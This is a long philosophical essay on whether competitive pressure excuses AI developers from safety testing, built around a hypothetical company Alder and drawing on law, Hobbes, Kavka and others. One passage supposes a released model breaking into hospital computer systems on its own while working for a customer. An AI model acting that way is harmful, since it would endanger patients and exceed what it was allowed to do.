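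China competes in AI. It announced years ago that it aimed to lead the world by 2030, and Chinese companies now sell models not far behind the American ones. But it is doubtful that the Chinese state is racing toward superintelligence and would use it to dominate the world, although public behavior is weak evidence about secret programs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage stating that the existing race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States. If so, a developer's closest rivals are under the same legislature and easy to contact, so competition constrains the developer much less than a contest between hostile states would.

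The potential returns from AI also encourage racing, and they would remain even if executives stopped talking about China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing games in which races sometimes emerged purely between companies, and attributes the temptation to race to the enormous potential returns in money, power and control.

Talk of a race can also preserve competitive pressure by discouraging laws that would relieve it. A rule that made every American developer test for three months would remove much of Alder's disadvantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI companies use national security arguments against such rules, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's advice to "outrace" China instead of adopting European-style regulation. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed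 the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that has told legislators that regulation would lose the race can hardly excuse itself later by saying that its rivals are unregulated. But one company's speeches may have changed few votes, and a company that truthfully reports a rival's progress is describing competition that already exists.

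### Who made the constraint

Developers can answer that they joined a race that had already begun. That lessens their contribution to the pressure, and a newcomer that has done little to speed up its rivals can truthfully say it did not create it. But joining late also strengthens the case that they could foresee the consequences, because a firm that enters an obvious race can expect rivals to push it into cutting corners, while the first firm in a new field may not.

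Another answer is that Alder must honor the contract even if signing it was unwise. Its supplier may have built a data center in reliance on the January contract, so Alder has a duty to pay. But the hospitals were not party to that contract, and Alder could not sign away what it owed them. The contract also required only payment, not skipping the test. Alder might meet the payments by selling shares, cutting other projects or renegotiating the dates. The contract makes the test impossible only if all of these fail.

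Junior employees have the strongest claim that they did not help create the constraint. A tester who joined Alder in March did not sign the January contract or lobby any senator, and she cannot run a three-month test if the directors release the model in two weeks. Their decision is an outside constraint on her. She still has duties she can fulfil, such as accurately reporting what she found. A new chief executive has only part of this excuse. She is not personally to blame for her predecessor's contract, but she now speaks for Alder, which is still to blame because it remains the same company when its management changes.

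So the same inability can excuse one developer and not another. If Alder could not finish the test because its bank had collapsed without warning, it would have a good excuse. When bad luck and a developer's own choice both contribute, the excuse depends on what would have happened without that choice. Suppose that Alder had a reserve of $50 million, that the January contract left it $70 million short, and that a fire then cost it another $30 million. The reserve would have covered the fire alone, so Alder is to blame because of the contract. If the fire had cost $60 million, Alder would have been unable to finish the test even without the contract. It could still be criticized for recklessness in January, but the contract would not be the reason the hospitals went unprotected.

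This kind of excuse is also harder to use twice. Alder may be stuck in April with the contract it signed in January. But if it signs a larger one the following January, again without a clause that lets it postpone payments during a safety test, it will know from experience what it is giving up.

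## How much loss a developer must accept

Suppose Alder could have paid its April bill after all by selling new shares at a low price. Then it could have run the three-month test, and its remaining defense is that the test would have cost too much. Most people accept that there is a limit to how much a person is morally required to sacrifice, but they set that limit much higher when the sacrifice is needed to avoid harming others than when it is needed to help them.

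### Harming and failing to help

Few people think that someone must give up their life to save two strangers. A moral theory that requires this faces the demandingness objection, which is that it demands too much of people. Duties not to harm can also require sacrifice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, someone who can make money only by lying must do without the money. On the common view that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to help, the threat of losing both legs might permit a person to let a stranger die, but not to kill one.

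The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several explanations of how doing harm differs from allowing it. Warren Quinn argued that if others could injure a man whenever they gained more than he lost, he would have no real say over his own body. Frances Kamm points out that a person we fail to save loses only what he would have had with our help. The hospitals had working networks before Alder built anything, and they are asking only that Alder not endanger them.

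James Rachels doubted that the distinction matters in itself. He imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who plans to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is when unjustified. Police need less justification than a neighbor does to enter someone's home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbor's. If Quinn is right, the distinction matters for Alder, because Alder is offering a justification.

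Releasing a risky model mostly counts as doing harm rather than allowing it. The clearest case is a model that breaks into a hospital's computer systems on its own while working for the company or a customer. Quinn thinks a machine can act on a person's behalf. In his example, a passenger could stop a train but lets it crush someone on the track because he wants to reach his destination, and Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person.

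A release that a criminal then exploits is harder to classify. Philippa Foot distinguished starting a harmful sequence of events from enabling one by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and she counted enabling as a way of allowing harm. Alder could say that it only removed a barrier, the attackers' lack of skill, but it built the product that removed it and sells that product for profit. A company that had a tool for defending hospitals and kept it to itself would merely be failing to help. The criminal is more to blame than Alder, which may reduce the loss Alder must accept, but not to as little as a bystander would have to accept.

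Harming people does not become failing to help them just because it was uncertain whether an attack would happen. A poisoner whose victim had a 20% chance of surviving has still killed him if he dies. The same is true when the developer's fault is an omission, such as skipping a test. A driver who sets off without checking faulty brakes and hits a pedestrian has still harmed that person.

A developer's losses must still count for something. Lichtenberg observes that people now learn that their most ordinary activities may harm others in ways they had never considered, so it has become very difficult to avoid harming anyone. Almost any capable model will help some criminal somewhere, and a developer that had to prevent all such help would have to close.

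Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's own losses can ever justify breaching a duty not to harm. Some think they count a little. If killing an innocent person were permissible only to save 100 others, it might also be permissible to save 90 if the killer is one of them. Others think the agent's own interests count for nothing against such a duty. Even the more lenient view would do little to excuse Alder, which stands to lose only money.

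Alder might object that it could bear one delay, but that every new model will bring another. This is a good objection to repeated demands for help, since someone who has rescued children from a long series of ponds may at some point go home. But it doesn't excuse harming people, just as a driver who is late because he has braked for ten cyclists still may not run over the eleventh.

### Whose loss it is when a company fails

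If the delay would bankrupt Alder, the loss may seem different in kind, as though the company would die. Most philosophers who discuss the question think companies have no moral claims of their own. *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025) disagrees, and bases their moral standing on intelligence and preferences rather than the capacity to feel. Even if that is right, a company's preference for staying in business would count for little against the lives of patients.

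Alder's failure would matter mainly because of its effects on people. Its employees would lose their jobs, though many of its engineers would probably find others quickly, some of them at Birch. Its investors would lose money they had knowingly risked for profit. Its customers would have to switch to another model, which could seriously disrupt a business that had built its systems around Alder's. The directors should count all these losses, but if they then add "the survival of Alder" as a further loss, they are counting the same losses twice.

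### What a delay is worth

Suppose that the delay would cost $500 million and would remove a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. On average, it would prevent 100 deaths. Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide, for instance, whether to pay for a safer road junction. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million per death prevented, for analyses with a base year of 2025. At a slightly lower $13 million, the expected harm is

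0.01 × 10,000 × $13 million = $1.3 billion,

so the delay is worth more than twice what it costs. If the chance of the attack is only 0.1%, the expected harm is $130 million, and the delay costs almost four times as much as it saves. The two sides are equal at a chance of about 0.38%, or one in 260.

Alder cannot estimate the chance that precisely. Its staff might think there is a 10% chance that the weakness is general and, if it is, a 10% chance that somebody uses it for an attack on this scale, which gives 1% overall. A less worried team that put both figures at 3% would get 0.09%, which reverses the answer. Alder profits from the lower estimate, and running the test is the best way to find out which team is right.

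The $500 million also needs checking because it is the loss to Alder alone, which is usually what companies mean when they say a precaution costs too much. If Alder's customers go to Birch during the delay, Birch gains much of what Alder loses, and a cost-benefit analysis for society as a whole does not count money that changes hands. Suppose $400 million of the loss is profit that moves to Birch. The delay then costs society $100 million and is worth it even if the chance of an attack is 0.1%.

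Now suppose that the whole $500 million is a real loss to society. At a 1% chance, Alder should wait under both cost-benefit reasoning and a view based on the patients' rights. At 0.1%, the two views can conflict. Cost-benefit reasoning permits the release, although it causes ten deaths on average. A defender of rights can object that the patients did not agree to the risk and gain nothing from it, and that savings for other people cannot make up for this. The conflict is sharper if delay is more expensive. If waiting cost $2 billion, cost-benefit reasoning would favor release even at a 1% chance, with 100 expected deaths.

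The rights-based view has its own difficulty, which is defining how large a risk must be before it violates anyone's rights. If the danger is spread evenly over 10 million patients, a 0.1% chance of the attack gives each patient a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and a 1% chance gives each one in 100,000. Risks that small may be no worse than those of ordinary driving, which hardly anyone thinks violates pedestrians' rights. A theory based only on the risk to each individual might therefore permit a release that cost-benefit reasoning forbids.

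But pedestrians also benefit from a society with cars, if only because ambulances and delivery vans use the roads. The patients gain little or nothing if Alder reaches the market two weeks before Birch. This lack of benefit makes even a small risk harder to justify to them, and it is a better reason for caution than the size of the risk to each patient.

Cost-benefit reasoning is still a useful minimum standard. A developer that says safety costs too much is relying on a comparison of costs and benefits, so its argument fails if the benefits of safety are greater. Even if the costs are greater, the developer still has to explain why the people who bear the risk should accept it.

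### Duress

Alder's chief executive might say instead that the company had no real choice, like a bank teller who opens the safe because a robber is pointing a gun at her. The law excuses such people only within narrow limits. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), written for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that the defendant must have had good reason to fear death or serious injury, and that the threat must be one to which a sober person of reasonable firmness might also have given in. Even then, duress is no defense to murder. American common law is similar. *General Principles*, from a textbook chapter on duress, lists economic hardship among the threats that are not enough. The commentary on the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, also rules out threats to property or reputation, as quoted in *Duress*, from the same chapter.

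One English case resembles the position of a company in debt. A loan shark threatened a man called Cole and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a loan, so Cole robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal refused him the defense of duress because the lender had told him to repay the loan, not to commit robbery. Alder's investors and suppliers also want money, but they have not told it to skip the test or threatened anyone with violence. The law also restricts the defense for people who could have foreseen the pressure. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Duress* (1972), it is unavailable to defendants who recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was probable.

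Moral judgment can be more generous than criminal law, which has to draw a line that courts can apply. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we pardon people who do wrong under pressure nobody could bear, though he thinks a person should die rather than commit certain acts. He also discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save himself and the crew, as any sensible person would. Alder does the opposite, since it risks lives to avoid a business loss.

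Rich (2018), in *Can Corporations Experience Duress?*, argues that a company can act from fear, though this is not obvious, but that companies will be able to use duress as an excuse less often than people. One reason is that a company continues to exist only because its members choose to keep acting together. If Alder can survive only by endangering others, its members can close it, which is a kind of escape that a person under threat does not have.

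Individual employees have a better claim to be excused than developers do. If Alder's managers threaten to fire a tester unless she stays silent about the fault, she may lose her home or her right to remain in the country if she speaks up. No criminal court would call this duress, but it is reasonable to blame her much less than the managers who threatened her.

### When nobody else takes the precaution

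Developers may also say that they took as much care as anyone else in the industry. The best-known American answer to this defense is Judge Learned Hand's ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugboat case mentioned earlier. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia toward New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a radio forecast. The two tugs' captains missed the forecasts because the only radios on board were the captains' own sets, which did not work.

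Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could truthfully say it had followed the usual practice. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually common care, but warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must ultimately decide what care requires, he wrote, and some precautions are so important that a company is at fault for omitting them even if every other company does the same. He added that where some had thought a device necessary, they were right and the others too slack.

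The case is still good law. The US Supreme Court declined to review it, and a New Jersey appeals court relied on Hand's rule in 2003 in a suit against a hotel. The American Law Institute's current restatement of negligence law also treats following custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof of it. The main exception is medicine, where American courts have traditionally used the profession's own practice as the standard.

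The rule considerably weakens the appeal to custom, especially after 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models over safety concerns. A rival can no longer say that nobody in the industry does so. But the case does not settle how expensive a precaution can be and still be required. Hand stressed that a good radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, whereas a test that takes three months and costs $500 million is expensive and may not give an answer.

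The barges' owner was also at fault, because the lost barges leaked and their pumps failed. The court still held each tug liable for half the loss of its barge. Similarly, Alder could not escape responsibility by showing that the hospitals had neglected their own security.

### What directors owe to shareholders

Alder's directors may feel they have no right to be generous with other people's money. Rauterberg (2016), in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, quotes the economist Milton Friedman's claim that "the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits". If the directors owe it to the shareholders to increase profits, they might seem obliged to release the model.

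Shareholders cannot authorize directors to do what would be wrong for the shareholders to do themselves. If it would be wrong for an investor to endanger a hospital for money, it is also wrong for her to hire someone to do it. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that an agent's duty to a principal can make a permissible act obligatory but cannot make a forbidden act permissible. The duty to shareholders therefore matters only after the directors have established, on other grounds, that a release is permissible.

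Company law also gives directors more freedom than this defense implies. American courts rarely second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith, with adequate information and no conflict of interest. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court told Henry Ford that a company exists mainly for its shareholders' profit, and upheld an order to pay them a large dividend. But it refused to stop him from building an expensive new plant, because judges are not business experts. A board that delays a model to avoid lawsuits and a ruined reputation is making an ordinary business decision.

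Directors can even be sued for neglecting safety. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, a shareholder claimed that the company's directors had made no good-faith effort to oversee food safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed.

Anthropic's directors have still more room to delay, because the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against other interests. OpenAI's main operating company has the same form, so neither company can plausibly say that its duty to shareholders forbids a delay. But the form gives the hospitals little direct protection, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

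### Competing hard and competing unfairly

Heath's own theory of business ethics gives competition more weight than most do, which makes it a good test of Alder's defense. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* explains that he thinks everyday morality is poorly suited to business. A football player about to kick the winning goal should not ask how he would feel if the other team did it to him, and a gas station owner should not ask the same about a competitor before cutting prices.

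Heath justifies the pursuit of profit by its results. Under the right conditions, competition leads to an efficient outcome, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. These conditions fail when firms push their costs onto outsiders or know important things that their customers don't. Firms that profit from such market failures undermine the benefits that justify letting them seek profit. Heath therefore asks firms to reduce these failures and not to oppose regulation that corrects them.

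On this view, Alder may undercut Birch's prices, hire away its engineers and release first because it works faster, even if this bankrupts Birch. But Alder must not get ahead by skipping the test, because that saves it money by leaving the hospitals with the risk. It also must not hide the trial results from customers or lobby against a law that would require every developer to run such tests. Someone who supports vigorous competition can therefore still reject Alder's excuse.

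Critics doubt that the theory works in real markets. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* objects that markets would not tend toward efficiency if managers never exploited market failures but everyone else did. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, adds a point economists have long known, that when a market has several defects, correcting one does not necessarily make it more efficient. This is a serious problem for Heath, because he deliberately avoids basing his rules on rights or fairness. It is less of a problem for the hospitals, because Alder's duty not to endanger them does not depend on whether the AI market is efficient.

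### The patients who would benefit

Delay also harms patients, which is a much better reply for developers than lost profit. Suppose Alder's model helps doctors catch dangerous drug interactions and would save 40 lives a month. A three-month delay would let 120 patients die to prevent an expected 100 deaths. At $13 million a life, counting those patients raises the cost of the delay from $500 million to $2.06 billion, well above the $1.3 billion value of the deaths it prevents. A critic who counts the possible victims of an attack has to count these patients too.

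A rights-based view would still distinguish the two groups, because the release would harm the 100, who would have lived without Alder, whereas withholding it would fail to help the 120. If harming is harder to justify than failing to help, a difference of 20 lives is not enough to justify the release. The distinction is less convincing if the same people face both the risk and the benefit. Patients who knew the figures might well choose the release, and their agreement would matter a great deal because Quinn bases their right on having a say. Alder would have to ask them or someone who can fairly speak for them, such as the hospitals.

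Alder may not have to choose between the two groups, either. It could release the model only to hospitals, for checking prescriptions, until it finished the security test. The benefits lost by waiting justify an immediate general release only if no narrower release would provide them.

Competition also weakens the reply. Birch will release a comparable model in two weeks, so if doctors can use that one instead, Alder's delay deprives patients of two weeks of benefit rather than three months. The delay would then lead to about 18 deaths, and its total cost would fall to roughly $740 million, which is again less than the expected harm. However, if Birch's model is equally easy to misuse, Alder's delay may also prevent fewer attacks. The reply is stronger against a delay that binds every developer, because doctors would then have no such model for three months and all 120 deaths would count.

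## When rivals do not do their part

Alder's chief executive might accept that the company could afford the test but still object that it is unfair to make Alder pay for one. If Alder waits three months while Birch releases on schedule, Alder loses customers to a less careful rival. This objection differs from the claim that safety costs too much, because a developer could raise it over even a small loss. It treats moral rules as a bargain that nobody has to keep if the other side ignores it.

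### Hobbes and the lone complier

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave this idea its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people living without a government, each free to attack the others. He argued that it is rational for them to seek peace, and from this he derived rules he called laws of nature, such as keeping agreements and treating others as equals. In chapter 15 he says that these laws always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, meaning that people must want them to take effect. But they do not always bind *in foro externo*, in outward conduct, because a man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin".

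Hobbes limits this exemption. He thinks everyone must seek peace as far as they can hope to get it, and must be willing to give up their freedom to do as they like once others will do the same. Their effort must be "unfeigned and constant". Someone who has "sufficient security" that others will follow the rules, and still breaks them, is choosing war. So a developer that followed Hobbes could skip a ruinous precaution while its rivals skipped it, but it would have to work for an arrangement in which they all took it. If it lobbied against a law requiring the precaution, it could no longer claim the exemption.

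Alder doesn't fit the exemption well anyway. Hobbes was writing about people who might lose their lives, whereas Alder might lose customers, in a country whose courts protect its property and enforce its contracts. Hobbes says that where a power exists to enforce agreements, the party that has to act first can't reasonably fear that the other will break the agreement, and so must keep it. Alder can answer that no court will make Birch run a test, so on this point it is partly in the position the exemption covers. But Hobbes also writes that anyone who fights for "things superfluous", meaning more than they need, is guilty of the war that follows. That would apply to a company that neglects safety to turn a good year into a record one.

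The theory is weakest on bystanders. In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes says that someone who "plunders plunderers" acts fairly, and that a few laws, such as the one against cruelty, hold even in war because breaking them helps nobody survive. But he also holds that people can wrong only those they have made an agreement with. Needlessly harming anyone else breaks the law of nature, but it wrongs God rather than the person harmed. The hospitals have no agreement with Alder, so under this theory they would have no complaint of their own.

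### When two wrongs make a right

Gregory Kavka, in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), applied Hobbes to business and gave bystanders more protection. He distinguishes offensive violations of a moral rule, which aim to gain an advantage over people who keep it, from defensive ones, which aim to avoid a disadvantage against people who break it. He considers offensive violations wrong but defensive ones often permissible. In one of his cases, two distrustful rivals are stuck in an elevator, pointing guns at each other. Each may keep his gun up as long as the other does. Both may have got there without doing anything wrong, since each may have heard from a usually reliable source that the other meant to kill him.

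Kavka's main business example is a widget manufacturer with a contract to supply a foreign government. Corrupt officials take power there and demand a bribe. Foreign competitors would gladly pay it, and the manufacturer does not think refusing would reduce the corruption. His life's work and that of many employees depend on the sale, and his own country has no law against foreign bribery. Kavka thinks it is morally permissible for the manufacturer to pay.

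Alder could say it is in the same position, because Birch will take its customers if it waits. Kavka sets four restrictions on this defense, and the first two come from Hobbes.

Kavka requires that no effective legal authority is already enforcing the rule. An authority is effective if it deters violations in practice, rather than only forbidding them on paper. Alder probably meets this condition, because no law makes Birch finish such a test before a release.

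The firm's rivals must also be able to destroy it. Kavka denies the defense to companies so large or dominant that their competitors' cheating doesn't threaten their survival. A start-up with one product might qualify. Alder could have paid its bills by selling shares, so it would have to show that one late release would put it out of business, rather than only cause it to lose its lead.

Kavka thinks a company's right to defend itself derives from that of its owners or employees, so their vital interests must depend on the firm's survival. This too is doubtful for Alder, because its engineers could find other work and its investors knowingly took a risk.

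Finally, the interests a developer is protecting must outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders and the harm and unfairness to competitors who still keep the rule. In Kavka's original elevator case, each gun endangers only the other gunman. He then fills the elevator with children who could die in a shootout, and finds it highly debatable whether either man may keep his gun up. Like the children, the hospitals are bystanders who have broken no rule, and Alder's place in the market is worth much less than a gunman's life.

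Kavka considers a company that might advertise a dangerous product deceptively to survive against an unscrupulous rival. None of his restrictions clearly and completely rules this out, but he thinks that together they make it wrong. Alder's case is at least as bad. Kavka allows that someone with a lot at stake may deserve an excuse, though not permission, if the harm to others barely outweighs what they stand to lose. That might excuse a ten-person company whose founders would lose their homes, but it would hardly excuse a developer with billions of dollars.

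His point about honest competitors also applies if a third developer, Cedar, tests every model for three months. When Alder skips its test to keep up with Birch, it gains an advantage over Cedar. Even if Alder is defending itself against Birch, it is free-riding on Cedar, which may then give up testing too. Kavka thinks this danger gives industry leaders a special responsibility to keep the rules, because others are more likely to copy them. So leading developers, whose releases everyone else watches, have less right to the defense than those behind them.

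### When "everyone's doing it" counts

Green (1991), in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?*, proposes five conditions for deciding when undesirable conduct is justified because it is common. One is that refraining would unavoidably harm the firm. Green counts a harm as unavoidable if every way of escaping it would cause a greater one, such as going out of business. Alder would unavoidably lose some sales by testing, although it could have avoided bankruptcy. Another condition limits how much the conduct may harm others. The danger to the hospitals counts against Alder under this condition, as it does under Kavka's last restriction.

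Two further conditions concern whether a firm's example would encourage bad conduct if it joins in, or discourage it if it refrains. Green asks both what effect one firm's choice has and what would follow if everyone knew that such conduct was acceptable. Alder would need a public rule like "a developer may skip a safety test when a rival is about to release". In a competitive industry some rival is nearly always about to release, so this rule would let developers skip every test.

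Alder also cannot assume that its restraint would have no influence on its rivals. Models of AI races differ on how much one firm's caution slows the others, but in the race game played for £2, players were more likely to choose the safe move if their rival had just chosen it.

Green's remaining condition is that refraining would unavoidably cause serious harm to other people. He thinks of it as the *Judenrat* condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe. Their members often argued that they had to cooperate because the Germans would otherwise take control and cause even worse suffering. Green accepts the logic of this argument but notes that its factual claims usually proved tragically mistaken. A developer uses the same logic, in incomparably less terrible circumstances, when it says that a worse company would lead if it stopped, and its argument also depends on the facts.

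In his reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, the philosopher Richard De George points out that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a moral justification. When Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if ten just men lived there, he did not argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did. Green's conditions are strict enough that they would rarely justify anything as harmful as what De George has in mind, and they do not justify Alder.

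### Who takes up the slack

Philosophers have also asked what people owe when others fail to help. In an example based on Peter Singer's work, ten adults come upon a pond where ten children are drowning. Each adult ought to save one child, but nine walk away. The tenth could save all the children.

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, holds that the duty to help others belongs to everyone collectively and that each person owes only a fair share. That share does not grow when other people fail to do theirs. Murphy accepts that some sudden emergencies may be exceptions, so he need not say that an adult who has saved one child may leave while others still need rescue. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, argues that people must do what others have left undone when someone is in dire need and the burden is reasonable.

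She objects that Murphy has to fix everyone's share at some starting point and never change it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, suppose that one adult saves all ten children at no noticeable cost. If the shares were fixed, the other nine adults would each still have a duty to save a child, though no children were left in the water. The natural reply is that their duties lapse because nothing remains to be done. But if one person's success can reduce the others' duties, it is hard to see why one person's failure could not increase them.

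David Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, raises the same problem about fishing quotas and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. His position, as Stemplowska reports it, lies between the other two. On that account, those who shirked remain responsible for the shortfall, so people who have done their share have no enforceable duty to do more, but they do have a humanitarian obligation to help.

Suppose ten AI developers each ought to pay $10 million into a fund that replaces hospitals' outdated software, and five refuse. On Murphy's view, the other five still owe $10 million each. On Stemplowska's, they owe $20 million each if the hospitals are in dire need and the companies can reasonably afford it. On Miller's, a regulator could demand $10 million from each but could only appeal to their humanity for the rest.

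Stemplowska has the better case, because the hospitals need the software just as much when half the donors refuse. But the five that pay double can fairly complain. Finley (2023) argues in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that people who shirk wrong both those they fail to rescue and those who have to do more as a result. Finley is inclined to agree with the philosopher Anja Karnein that this unfairness does not weaken the duty to take up the slack. It counts against the people who shirked, who may owe compensation. The five willing developers could therefore demand money from the five that refused, but they would still have to protect the hospitals.

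### Risks that a firm creates itself

All of these philosophers are arguing mainly about duties to help others. Alder's test is a precaution against a danger that Alder itself would create, and Murphy does not extend his view to duties of that kind. He writes that where a moral rule forbids killing, "we are not in it together, but each on our own", and nobody's duty not to kill ends once they have done a fair share.

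Taking up Birch's slack would mean testing Birch's model too, or paying for the damage that model did. When Alder tests its own model, it is therefore doing only its own share. Even the philosopher most sympathetic to people who have done their share does not permit Alder to skip that test.

Other people's wrongdoing can even make a duty not to harm stricter. In Stemplowska's example, someone who sees a glass being poisoned must not pass it to a thirsty person, though she could have passed it without the poison. Suppose Birch's model has already helped criminals collect hospital passwords. Instructions for moving around inside a hospital's network might have been nearly useless to them before, but are now dangerous. Birch's carelessness therefore gives Alder a reason to test more thoroughly.

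Alder still has a grievance, because Birch's haste makes the test more expensive. If Finley's account also applies to precautions, Birch wrongs Alder as well as the hospitals. But Stemplowska argues that an otherwise acceptable burden of aiding people in dire need does not become unreasonable just because it is unfair. This should apply at least as strongly to a duty not to endanger people. Suppose Alder had no rivals, but the test would cost it $500 million because it fell in the busiest season. If Alder would have to accept that loss for the patients' sake, it must also accept it when the money goes to Birch.

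The comparison with shared burdens is more useful for dangers that companies create only together. In Miller's fishing example, the stock shrinks if the total catch is too large. If other countries have already caught too much, one country's restraint may save very little. Green quotes the philosopher Kurt Baier's argument that if the only reason to refrain is to avert bad consequences, and nobody can avert them, there is no reason to make the sacrifice. The pace of AI research may be partly like this. If developers together are moving faster than governments can respond, one developer slowing down may not give governments much more time.

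But Baier's argument applies only if one developer's restraint achieves nothing, not if it merely achieves less than everyone's restraint would. Alder's test could prevent attacks that exploit Alder's model even if Birch never tests anything. The attackers might use Birch's model instead, but Alder needs more evidence for that than Birch's carelessness.

### How much assurance is enough

Where a duty does depend on what others do, a firm needs to know how sure it must be that they will do their part. Hobbes asks for "sufficient security" but gives no figure. In the original payoff table, no amount of assurance would be enough, because a firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does.

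Now suppose that many customers refuse to buy an untested model when a tested one is on sale. A firm that goes fast alone then gains only 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. If p is the probability that Birch will be careful, Alder can expect 3p from being careful. From being fast it can expect

2p + (1 − p) = p + 1.

Being careful is at least as good once 3p ≥ p + 1, or p ≥ 1/2.

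In general, if a firm that goes fast alone loses t points because customers disapprove, Alder does at least as well by being careful once p ≥ 1/t. If t is 1, being careful matches going fast only if Birch is certain to be careful. If t is 4, a one-in-four chance that Birch will be careful is enough. Better information about Birch can therefore make up for a smaller penalty to some extent, and the less the two firms trust each other, the larger the penalty has to be.

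A chief executive who says "we would test if we knew that Birch would" is claiming that Alder's payoffs are like those in the revised table. If that is true, good evidence that Birch is testing should be enough to persuade Alder to test. If Alder then finds another reason to hurry, the claim was probably false.

These calculations show only what is best for Alder. In the original table, going fast gains Alder 1 point whatever Birch does. If Alder counted the danger to the hospitals as a loss of more than 1 point, it would have most reason to test even if it were certain that Birch would not. It needs assurance that Birch will test only if it gives the hospitals little or no weight.

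### Which duties depend on reciprocity

Alder's safety duty does not depend on Birch keeping its own if Alder owes the duty to outsiders and can protect them by acting alone. Alder must still test its own model, protect it from theft, keep it inside its test environment and warn the hospitals about faults that endanger them. Birch's conduct can make these duties harder to meet, and a large enough burden might matter. But the hospitals never agreed to bear the risk in exchange for Birch's good behavior, so Birch's bad behavior does not remove their claim to protection.

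Duties that divide a burden among competitors are different, because they ask each firm to give up something it would otherwise be free to do, and giving that up is reasonable only if others do too. Suppose Alder and Birch agree to release no new models for six months, and Birch releases one after two weeks. Alder may then release its own, provided it has passed its safety tests. The same applies to a joint limit on the computing power each firm uses for research.

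Hobbes sensibly adds that fear releases someone from such an agreement only if it comes from something that happened after the promise, because whatever did not stop them from promising should not stop them from performing. If Alder knew when it signed that Birch had a poor reputation, it cannot cite that reputation to justify breaking the agreement first.

Holding back a model can be either kind of duty. Alder must withhold a model that is too dangerous to release, whatever Birch does. But if the model is safe and Alder would withhold it only to slow the race, its duty to do so depends largely on whether others will slow down too. Disclosure can also be either kind of duty. Alder may reasonably ask Birch to share the cost of developing expensive testing tools. But if Alder discovers that Birch's model can break into hospitals' systems, it should warn the hospitals even if Birch has never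 shared anything, because they would suffer if Alder stayed silent.

When rivals refuse to reciprocate, a developer still owes what Hobbes calls endeavor. It must be ready to do its part and must not make an agreement harder to reach. A developer that says it would slow down if others did, but has never told them its terms, has not met even this duty.

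## The argument that a worse developer would take the lead

Suppose Alder is ready to slow down, has told Birch its terms, and has heard nothing back. It might now argue that waiting would leave the hospitals less safe, because Birch would take the lead and Birch tests nothing. This replacement argument is the most serious defense a developer can offer, because it appeals to the interests of the people at risk and not to the company's own. It has four premises:

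1. Someone will build the dangerous technology whether or not we do.
2. The developer that led in our place would be less careful.
3. By keeping pace, we gain real influence over how the technology develops.
4. That influence reduces the danger by more than our own work adds to it.

A developer that accepts all four concludes that it may keep pace, and perhaps that it ought to.

The argument is meant to justify racing, not just excuse it. If its premises are true, Alder does nothing wrong by racing and can do it again next year. If a premise is false, Alder was wrong to race, and sincerely believing the premise gives it at most an excuse. The strength of that excuse depends on how carefully Alder checked the premise, because a company that stands to earn billions from a belief has reason to distrust it.

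### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People who use it to defend selling arms to a brutal government or working on chemical weapons agree that the work is bad, but say that someone else would do it if they refused. Glover took the defense seriously because refusing saves nobody directly if a replacement would do the same work equally well. But refusing can have indirect effects. One person's refusal may encourage others to refuse, and each person who joins makes joining look more normal. A developer that considers only the model its rival would have built anyway ignores these effects.

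Some people would refuse to take part whatever the effects. Glover discusses a remark by the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Bernard Williams defended a related idea in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George is a chemist who needs a job but deeply opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a post. If he declines, the post will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams disagreed because he thought that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that a morality that made George drop his deepest convictions whenever someone worse was waiting would destroy his integrity.

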